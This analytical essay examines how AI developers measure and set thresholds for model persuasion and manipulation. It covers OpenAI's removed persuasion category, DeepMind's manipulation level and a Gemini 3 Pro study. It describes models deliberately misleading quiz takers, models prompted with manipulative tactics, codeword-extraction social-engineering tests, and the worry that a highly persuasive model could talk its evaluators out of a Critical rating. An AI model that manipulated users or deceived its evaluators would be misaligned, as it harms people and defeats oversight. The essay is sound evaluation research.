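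Those participants reported how they intended to vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured actual votes in a field experiment whose advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts that received them was also small. They acknowledge exceptions in other research, but a typical national campaign changes few votes for each person it contacts.

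### Why High may be easier to reach than Medium

These results create a problem for the order of OpenAI's levels. The op-eds in the 2018 trial, an example of the Medium level, raised agreement among online workers by 13 to 20 percentage points, while campaign contact in a general election raises a candidate's support by about 0.13 points. If an evaluator compares effects per person, a model could match the national campaign with a hundredth of the effect it needs to match an op-ed.

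Part of the gap comes from the outcomes, because a vote for a candidate is harder to change than an opinion on rail spending. The op-ed readers were also a captive audience, and advertising performs much better under similar conditions. In the 2026 trial by Chen and colleagues, a campaign video raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 points, while the models raised it by 20.3. High could mean matching a campaign's effect on each person, which models had arguably done by August 2025, or matching its total influence, which none of these trials tested.

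An evaluator who used the effect on candidate choice as the benchmark would also need about 2.3 million people per group, the number the standard sample-size formula gives for detecting a 0.13-point effect in an evenly divided electorate. In a smaller trial, a model with no effect could appear to match the national campaign.

A more useful test would compare complete operations. Two similar campaigns, or two randomly chosen groups of districts, would have the same budget and the same amount of time. One would use the model and the other its usual methods, and researchers would count the votes each gained. A developer would have good reasons not to start such an experiment in a real election, but campaigns already run trials of their own methods. For example, Working America paid for and carried out the canvassing that Kalla and Broockman studied.

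### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the cost of reaching people. They began with two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, a conversation with the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for unauthorized immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About five points of the increase remained five weeks later. In the second, on three policies, the chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

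They then calculated how much a campaign would pay for each additional supporter who remained after a few weeks:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / lasting effect per person

For conventional campaigning, the researchers used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand viewings, or five cents each. People at home pay less attention than survey participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in the real world. They used the lowest of the experts' answers, 1%, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At five cents per viewing, that is $100 per person persuaded.

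They tested how much it cost to get people to talk to the chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then $1 per conversation, and estimated the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They assumed these conversations would have the full lasting effect of 5 points. The table gives their estimates and what the advertisements would cost if they kept 14% of their survey effect, which was the median expert's answer.

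| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 points | About $7 | About 294,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
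| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on assuming that it keeps all of its survey effect while the advertisements lose 99% of theirs. If the advertisements keep more than about 2%, they become cheaper than every chatbot method. Advertising would also be much cheaper at Google's own price estimates of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, which imply about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if the advertisements keep only 1% of their effect. However, real advertisements are usually shorter than the three-minute video behind the 5-point figure, so their initial effect may be smaller.

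Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since participants recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than those recruited through Meta. People who have chosen to have a conversation are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so it is reasonable to discount the chatbot's effect less. But the ranking depends on how much less, which the experiment did not estimate.

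The costs are more reliable, and they weaken OpenAI's argument about commoditized persuasion. Almost all the money went on finding someone to talk to. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, or roughly 1 to 2% of the total, so making the text free would barely reduce the cost. A better model does reduce the cost per voter, because each conversation achieves more. If the models in the 2026 trial kept their higher effect in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

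Reach was also limited. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If 130 million American adults saw it, and response rates and prices stayed the same, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation and 57,000 voters would be persuaded, at a cost of around $4 million. Response rates and prices would probably change at that scale, though. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots didn't yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as people used them more.

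Campaigns have since found other ways to start conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number used AI agents to text voters before the midterm elections, and that some of the agents tried to change voters' minds. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. At 5,000 a day, one campaign would need 600 days to hold the 3 million conversations in the earlier example, but many campaigns working at once could reach that total within an election season if enough voters replied.

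*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Text campaigns could test this forecast by randomly choosing which voters receive an AI conversation. The results would also help test the High level, because they would come from people who had not agreed to join a persuasion study. A model's potential influence could grow a great deal without the model becoming more persuasive if more people were willing to talk to it.

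### How many people are "almost anyone"?

At the Critical level, OpenAI dropped the human comparison and asked whether a model could get "almost anyone" to act against their "natural interest". It gave no percentage for "almost anyone", though the statistics would be easy with one. If a model succeeded with all of 59 randomly chosen people, an evaluator could be 95% confident that it would succeed with more than 95% of the population. For 99% of the population, the test would need 299 people.

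Finding a random sample is much harder because the people most likely to resist can refuse to take part. More than 99% of those who saw the paid Meta advertisement never had a real conversation with the chatbot. If "almost anyone" includes them, the model must first get their attention, but limiting the term to people who listen excludes many of the most resistant.

Average effects don't measure the share of people a model can persuade, either. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 moved all 100 points and the rest didn't move. To measure the share directly, an evaluator needs an action that almost nobody would take without persuasion, such as handing over a password, so that almost everyone who takes it has been persuaded.

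Simulated people are a poor substitute for human participants. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to steer a simulated voter towards a randomly chosen position over several rounds of conversation, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. But the voter was always OpenAI's o4-mini, chosen so that its initial opinion would stay constant. Even a 100% success rate would therefore have shown only that the models could persuade o4-mini.

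### Whose interest, and who decides?

"Natural interest" is harder to define than "almost anyone". Workers on strike give up wages and some people give a kidney to a stranger, all for something they value, and many would deny that they had acted against their interest. OpenAI did not specify whether interest meant money and health or whatever people would want after thinking it over. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* is relevant to the "take action" part of the definition, but taking part in politics usually isn't against a person's interest.

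Deception complicates this because people can act against their financial interest while believing they are serving it. In the trial that paired quiz takers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, participants did so when they accepted the model's wrong answers and earned less. If such cases count, the trial is mild evidence about Critical. Claude's misleading advice cut accuracy from 70% to 55%, whereas a model that could mislead almost anyone would have cut it to nearly zero. Claude was therefore far from Critical even when the stakes were low.

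The definition also leaves out how much resistance the model must overcome. People resist more when somebody has warned them, when they can consult a friend, or when they stand to lose their savings. A model might persuade almost anyone to give up £1 and almost nobody to give up £10,000. Two competent evaluators could therefore test the same model with different losses and conditions, and disagree about whether it was Critical.

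### What scams and secrets could show

OpenAI named "extracting secrets" among the dangers of a Critical model. Tests of deception and social engineering can provide partial evidence that a model is Critical, but they can't establish it.

An evaluator could give participants a codeword and pay them a bonus for keeping it from the model during a 15-minute conversation. The bonus would be £5, £20 or £100, depending on the participant, so the evaluator could plot how many people reveal the codeword at each amount. This would replace "natural interest" with a measurable loss, and participants would risk only the bonus. Skilled human social engineers could attempt the same task, to show whether the model's success was due to unusual skill or to careless participants.

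Such a test would be better at ruling Critical out than at confirming it. A model that fails to get the codeword from half the participants, even when performing at its best and with only a £5 bonus at stake, can't persuade almost anyone to make a serious sacrifice. Success would be harder to interpret. Participants who know they are in an experiment may guard the codeword more carefully than a real secret, or less carefully because they would lose only the bonus. An official with access to military secrets would also have training and much more to lose.

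Scam data have the opposite problem, because the losses are real but the victims are a selected group. A fraudster who writes to a million people and deceives one in a thousand has 1,000 victims, and can ignore everybody else. Rising losses could show that models had made fraud cheaper or more effective, but not that they could persuade a typical person. They would also show that a model far below the Critical level can do considerable damage. Mowshowitz warned against assuming that a model is safe because it can so far influence only a minority of people.

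### Would Critical come too late as a warning?

Mowshowitz's main objection to the Critical levels was that a developer should have stopped well before reaching them. OpenAI's rules halted further development if a model was still rated Critical with safeguards in place, but by then the dangerous model would already exist. Mowshowitz wrote that when a model is at or near Critical for persuasion, "no interaction with that system is safe", and recommended deleting it unless the developer had a very robust plan. The model might even persuade its evaluators that it was not Critical.

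Mowshowitz also doubted that ordinary tests would reveal the danger in advance. A model could use blackmail, seduction, bribery or faked public support, and a trial in which a chatbot argues about tuition fees doesn't test for these. Its ability to persuade could also increase suddenly between two rounds of testing. Mowshowitz suggested that a developer should instead stop when further development could plausibly take a model past the threshold.

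The best defense of setting Critical so high is that OpenAI never meant it to be the first warning. OpenAI could not release a model rated High after safeguards, so it would have had to act a whole level earlier. It had also promised to test models often and to forecast risks so that it had time to prepare. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the later revision, says the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. A very high top level can be useful in that system because it marks the point where even internal development must stop.

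But for persuasion, this reply works only if evaluators can recognize a High model. On one reading of the definition, models passed the High threshold in 2025. On another, an evaluator would have to estimate a model's influence on an entire country. A developer could therefore follow the rules in good faith, keep rating its models Medium, and get no warning before one reaches Critical.

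## Linking a level to severe harm, and OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025

A developer that can measure persuasion and assign a level still has to show that a model at that level is dangerous enough to hold back. OpenAI had not shown this in 2023, when its case for the upper levels rested on political harm rather than deaths or economic damage. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its framework, which set explicit criteria for which capabilities to include and left persuasion out.

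### Severe harm and the five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's 2023 threshold was nearly the same, with the same sum of money but "many individuals" instead of "thousands of people". The main change was a list of five criteria. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI makes the capability a tracked category, which it tests regularly and prepares safeguards for.

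| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path that someone can identify from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that leads to harm above the bar |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021 |
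| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could put right |

A capability that fails one or more of these tests can still become a "research category" if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI then works on threat models and evaluations for it, so it may become a tracked category later. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats and two kinds of model autonomy into this group, but not persuasion.

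OpenAI explained the decision briefly, writing that the framework is for risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria they failed, and it published no analysis. The wording suggests that severity was the problem, since the sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

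### Persuasion under each criterion

Persuasion meets the first criterion fairly easily, because OpenAI requires only that someone can identify a path to severe harm. A hostile group could use a model to talk people out of vaccination during a deadly epidemic, which could kill thousands, or to convince depositors that sound banks are about to fail, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Both paths depend on the choices of a great many people, who can consult a doctor or wait for the central bank to respond. This makes the harm less likely but still plausible.

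Measurability is a much bigger obstacle. The 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasive effect quite precisely, but OpenAI requires a test that tracks the potential for severe harm, and a campaign's influence also depends on how many people it reaches. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the removal reasonable. The researcher said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a weapons attack or a cyberattack. The best reply is that tests of biological ability don't track attacks perfectly either, and that even a rough measure could show when a model had become much more persuasive than its predecessors.

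Failing this criterion would justify making persuasion a research category, but not removing it altogether. OpenAI says that some research categories "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". That description fit persuasion in early 2025, when OpenAI had just based GPT-4.5's Medium rating on two games between language models.

Whether persuasion is severe enough depends on what counts as harm. A manipulated election could damage a country for years without killing anyone or causing a calculable financial loss. The winner might redirect hundreds of billions of dollars of public spending, but a developer could count that money as damage only if it judged the winner's policies to be harmful. Fraud losses are already in dollars and require no such political judgment, but reaching $200 billion would mean taking $2,000 from each of 100 million people. Courtney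 Radsch, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, argued that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. Under OpenAI's definition, such cases count only if they add up to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

Propaganda, scams and demagogues all existed before language models, but the risk could still be net new under OpenAI's criterion, which includes outcomes that were previously impossible at the same cost or scale. In 2023 the company had argued that models would make persuasion nearly free. If so, a small group could hold ten million tailored conversations, which would be new. However, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a campaign would still have to pay to find people to talk to. Because the criterion concerns outcomes, cheap text doesn't meet it unless influence also becomes cheap.

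The last criterion seems to favour exclusion, since persuasion usually takes time and people can often undo its results by correcting false stories or voting again. Most of the models' effect in the 2026 trial had disappeared after ten months. Mowshowitz accepts that a harm society can deal with after it starts may not belong in the framework. But persuasion can also prevent the remedy, because the people who should stop the harm "would be persuaded not to". Mowshowitz expects this problem to begin well below the Critical level. Trials of single conversations provide no direct evidence of the problem, because they can't show whether a society would lose the will to respond.

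However, OpenAI set a lower standard of proof for AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that category partly on the grounds that the risk was "potentially irremediable". The harm from an election could also be irremediable if the winner used the office to prevent the next fair vote.

### From a test score to an attack or an election

Each tracked category depends on a causal chain from a test result to severe harm. For biology, OpenAI sets the High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means relative to what these novices could do with the tools available in 2021.

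OpenAI tests the model on five stages of making and using a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests include troubleshooting laboratory work and using online tools to order materials. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a real laboratory.

The chain from a biological test to an attack has four main links:

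1. The model gives correct help with the difficult steps.
2. A novice with the model succeeds where a novice without it would fail.
3. Someone who wants to kill people uses that help to make and release the agent.
4. The agent kills or gravely injures thousands.

Evaluators can test the first link directly and the second with volunteers and harmless substitutes. For the fourth, they can draw on what scientists already know about the disease. They can't measure how many would-be attackers exist. The threshold is also vague, as Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. But a single capable attacker could be enough to complete the chain.

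To change an election, a model has to succeed with many people at once, and more of the links are missing.

| Link from a persuasion score to severe harm | Can a developer measure it before release? |
|---|---|
| The model shifts people's answers in a persuasion trial | Yes |
| It changes votes as well as survey answers | Partly, through field experiments with campaigns |
| Enough voters read its messages or talk to it | No, because this depends on who uses the model and how they find an audience |
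| The changes last until election day | Partly, through follow-up surveys |
| Opponents fail to cancel them | No |
| The remaining votes exceed the winning margin | No, because nobody knows the margin until the count |
| The new winner causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, and people will disagree about it even afterwards |

Field experiments by campaigns, and forecasts of the model's reach and the likely margin, could improve the estimates for most of these links. More data would not settle the last link, because even if OpenAI knew that a model would change the winner of an election, it would not know whether the result counted as severe harm under its own definition. To include elections, OpenAI would have had to treat damage to democracy as a severe harm in itself, whoever won.

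### Safeguards and the loss of a useful skill

In its illustrative scorecard of 2023, OpenAI imagined safeguards that cut a model's persuasive effectiveness "down to that of a low-quality article".

A model that explained everything as badly as a poor article would be much less useful. Teachers, for example, often have to persuade students that a familiar idea is wrong. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. In the 2026 trial, the models were more persuasive than human debaters largely because they made more factual claims. A developer could therefore probably make a model less persuasive by having it give less information, but that would weaken health advice as well as propaganda.

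By 2025, OpenAI had adopted a different principle, that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It listed three ways to stop malicious users, and each is harder to apply to persuasion than to biological weapons:

- The model can refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick it. Few people have a legitimate need for instructions on spreading a pathogen, but a health agency and a propagandist may both ask for a moving message to worried parents.
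- OpenAI can monitor use and stop offenders before they do too much damage. This requires it to recognize a campaign from requests that often look like ordinary office work.
- It can restrict the ability to trusted users. For persuasion, this would mean restricting conversation itself, which is the main thing a chatbot offers.

A low rating after safeguards are added could also be misleading. Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI's 2023 plan to repeat its tests with safeguards in place "totally inadequate", because safeguards usually stop someone who simply asks for help but fail against a user who knows how to get around them. OpenAI had promised to look for the worst case in these tests too, so the written plan was better than this criticism suggests. But a model that refused to write political articles could match the scorecard's low-quality article while keeping all of its ability to persuade.

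### What OpenAI removed and what it offered instead

OpenAI deleted the Low and Medium levels from every category, saying they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is partly true. Both levels permitted release, and OpenAI never rated a model's persuasion above Medium, so its persuasion ratings had no effect on which models it released. But safeguards also had to bring a High model down to Medium before OpenAI could release it. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do.

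Mowshowitz acknowledged that the lower levels might have no practical function, since every decent model was going to reach at least Medium, but still regretted losing them because they had let people place models on a common scale and ask how dangerous Medium was. The loss was greater for persuasion than for other categories. Low and Medium were the only persuasion levels with human comparators that a researcher could realistically recruit or buy, and nobody knew how to test OpenAI's remaining levels, High and Critical.

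In 2025, OpenAI kept two parts of the old persuasion category, social engineering and deception, within other research categories. It included "successful social engineering attacks" under long-range autonomy and put deception in a category on models that undermine safeguards. Both categories concern a model that acts on its own or against its developer, and neither covers a person who uses a model to change other people's opinions.

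For that risk, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers three substitutes. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which the company says prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The second is its restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and the third is its investigation of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being.

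These measures can limit harm, but none sets a capability threshold, a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would delay a release. The first two forbid certain uses regardless of the model's ability, and an investigation starts only after someone has begun to misuse the model. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before release.

### What misuse investigations can reveal

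OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows how the third substitute works in practice. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The center employed local people who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

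The operators also spread forgeries, which Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. One was a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

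The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI's access to the operators' accounts gave it evidence that outsiders would have struggled to get. The Russians had used ChatGPT to write reports in which they discussed wages and whom to hire and fire. Johnson explains that OpenAI's investigators concluded from these reports that the group was probably running the Social Research Center and not just working for it. OpenAI could also trace articles and forgeries from the accounts to news outlets, ban the accounts, and alert the authorities.

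It is much harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, its first rating that high, and rated the Iranian articles 4 and the comments 2. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes the scale as a measure of reach. A government denial shows that a rumour had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

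One of those claims shows the difficulty. The operators reported that they had posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which supports the claim that the fake reached the public. To find out whether it made Poles or Peruvians more hostile to Ukraine, researchers would need a comparison group that had not seen the stories.

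The report also does not establish how much the AI mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to create campaign content, since they mainly used ChatGPT for their internal reports. OpenAI thought that both campaigns closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had found that engagement probably depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted the material than on the use of AI-generated content.

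These findings give some support to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. The Russian campaign spread through forged recordings and a fake institution, so a less persuasive model might have served the operators almost as well. Testing the model's persuasiveness before release would have done little to predict the campaign's success.

But the findings cover only operations that OpenAI detected, and only the parts that passed through its products. An operator who uses another company's model or runs an open one leaves no trace in ChatGPT accounts. Detection can also be slow. The earliest article OpenAI linked to the Iranian campaign appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before the company announced the ban.

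These investigations also exclude some persuasion by definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts at influence that hide who is behind them or what they intend. A chatbot that openly argues for its owner's political views would not qualify, however many people it persuaded. OpenAI's usage rules might forbid running such a chatbot on the company's models, but a search for hidden operators would not measure its effect.

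### The dispute over the removal

OpenAI's main public argument was that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, which develops a technical standard for recording where images, video and other media come from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. This approach makes sense because voters remain exposed to every other model if one developer holds back a persuasive one, whereas a labelling standard or an election law can apply to all of them. Records of origin could also help journalists check forgeries like the recording of the consul, but they would do little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds its arguments convincing.

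Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, and that OpenAI could deal with Medium risks outside the framework. But Mowshowitz argued that no society-wide response could cope with a Critical model, and that OpenAI should not leave even a High model to others. On this view, the fact that current models were not yet that persuasive did not justify removing persuasion from the framework.

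OpenAI's treatment of biological threats also weakens its argument. At the Critical level for biology, it commits both to halting development until it has adequate safeguards and to helping improve public policy and pandemic preparedness. Governments and hospitals also have to prepare for biological threats, yet OpenAI kept those threats in the framework. The need for society-wide remedies gives OpenAI reason to do more than test its models, but it doesn't justify ending the tests.

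In Goldman and Kahn's article, Radsch called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris" and said the decision ignored context. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated media, thought "downgrading deception" was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. The article gives no evidence about the company's motive, and OpenAI had kept some work on deception in its research categories. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral and suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its existing usage rules.

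Not all of OpenAI's critics objected. Stein-Perlman thought dropping persuasion "seems right". Stein-Perlman was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less worried about their ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a better argument for narrowing the category to manipulation and deception than for removing it.

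Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up on" them. Outsiders could not check whether this had happened with persuasion, because OpenAI had never published the score that would count as High. The system cards had let them compare some scores from one model to the next, but in the 2025 framework OpenAI promised to publish capability results for its tracked categories, which no longer included persuasion.

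## Writing a threshold that does not rest on matching humans

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation to its own (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A CCL is a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind defined the new one by how far a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour and by the harm that would follow, without mentioning a human persuader.

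Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) described the threshold as exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps that label. DeepMind also calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent" and warns that it may change the level substantially.

### The threshold phrase by phrase

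The definition is a single sentence, and almost every phrase in it leaves the evaluator something to decide.

| Phrase | Effect on the threshold | What an evaluator must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities" | Leaves out honest argument | How to separate honest from manipulative influence in one conversation |
| "systematically and substantially" | Leaves out rare or trivial changes | How often, and how large |
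| "beliefs and behavior" | A change of opinion alone is not enough | Which actions count |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Limits the level to settings where mistakes are costly | Which settings |
| "over the course of interactions" | Covers conversations with the model | Whether one conversation is enough, or months of them |
| "additional expected harm" | Compares the harm with a world that lacks generative AI | How likely the harm would be in that world |
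| "at severe scale" | Ties the level to severe harm | Whether the event or the expected harm must be severe |

The wording about interactions excludes a propagandist who uses a model to write articles and publishes them elsewhere. The two influence operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 would probably fall outside the CCL, because their audiences did not talk to a chatbot. OpenAI's 2023 levels covered both articles and conversations.

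Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. For a single event, the additional expected harm is

(probability with the model − probability without generative AI) × damage

Suppose a manipulated bank run would cost $100 billion, and a model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The additional expected harm is $200 million a year. An evaluator who asks whether a severe event has become more likely would say the model has reached the level, but one who requires the expected harm itself to be severe might disagree. DeepMind uses the same phrase in its biological and cyber CCLs, so they have the same ambiguity.

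### A baseline without generative AI

In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines "additional" harm in these CCLs as harm relative to "a baseline without generative AI". This keeps the threshold from loosening as models improve. Suppose 20 people in 100 would follow some dangerous financial advice from a leaflet, 30 would follow it from last year's chatbot, and 32 from this year's. The new chatbot persuades two more people than last year's but 12 more than the leaflet. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could release many models in a row without ever finding a large increase. OpenAI's human comparators also provided a stable baseline, because people's ability to persuade changes little from year to year.

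Existing models also matter when DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse CCL, because it may consider "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind can conclude that its release adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

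The baseline will also become harder to observe. An evaluator can keep a control group away from chatbots during an experiment, but can't remove what its members have already learned from them.

### Whether the new level is easier to test

DeepMind's evaluators need participants, a control group and a decision for the participants to make. This is much better than OpenAI's upper levels, which require evaluators to find a "country-wide change agent" or work out how many people "almost anyone" means. However, DeepMind has published no figure for "substantially", so two evaluators with the same results could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold.

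DeepMind's definition also requires a judgement about harm. OpenAI's Medium level did not, so a good trial alone could establish it. Under DeepMind's definition, a model that changed the beliefs and behaviour of everyone in a trial would not reach the CCL unless the evaluator could explain how severe harm would follow. The links between a persuasion score and a changed election are still missing, and an evaluator who doubts any of them has grounds to say that the model has not reached the level.

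The framework has only one level for manipulation. In April 2026, DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme harm at a lower level of ability. It wrote them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for the risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop fairly slowly and believes society can defend itself. It treats this as a reason not to demand very costly protection against model theft. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable comes from a similar idea, but OpenAI uses it to exclude risks from its framework altogether. DeepMind still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for its biological and cyber CCLs.

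### How DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 people shows how DeepMind turns these phrases into experiments. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

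Both chat groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to pursue this goal using specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it the goal without mentioning those tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

| Subject | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
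|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a civic group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake some of a $1 bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two food supplements is preferable | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement |

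The amounts are for American participants. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this to participants afterwards in a video and a written text, followed by a compulsory quiz. They could not ethically cause real harm, so they looked for small losses that might add up to a large one across a society.

The control group's cards were also one-sided. For example, a participant whose cards favoured the risky fund read three arguments for it and three against the safe one. The experiment therefore measures how much a conversation with Gemini adds to a set of written arguments. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group instead chatted about a neutral topic, so a model only as persuasive as a good leaflet would have shown a clear effect in those trials but none in this experiment.

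The cards therefore function much like a comparator, and their quality affects how manipulative the model appears. They worked unusually well in the health experiments, where the model also did worst. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that presentation may be the reason. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as summaries of analysts' views, and the policy cards as summaries of the top search results.

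### Beliefs, petitions and money

The researchers counted two kinds of change in opinion. A belief was "strengthened" if a participant who was neutral or already leaned towards the model's side moved further that way. It "flipped" if a participant who began on the other side crossed the midpoint of 50. Someone who went from 49 to 51 had flipped, but someone who went from 5 to 45 had not, despite moving 20 times as far. These measures show how many people changed sides, which is useful if they are about to vote or invest, but not whether the typical change was large.

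The table shows where the chat groups differed significantly from the group that read the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both prompts higher | Both prompts higher | Both prompts higher | No difference |
| Finance | Both higher, explicit steering highest | Both prompts higher | No difference | Both prompts higher |
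| Health | Non-explicit prompt lower | Explicit steering higher | No difference | No difference |

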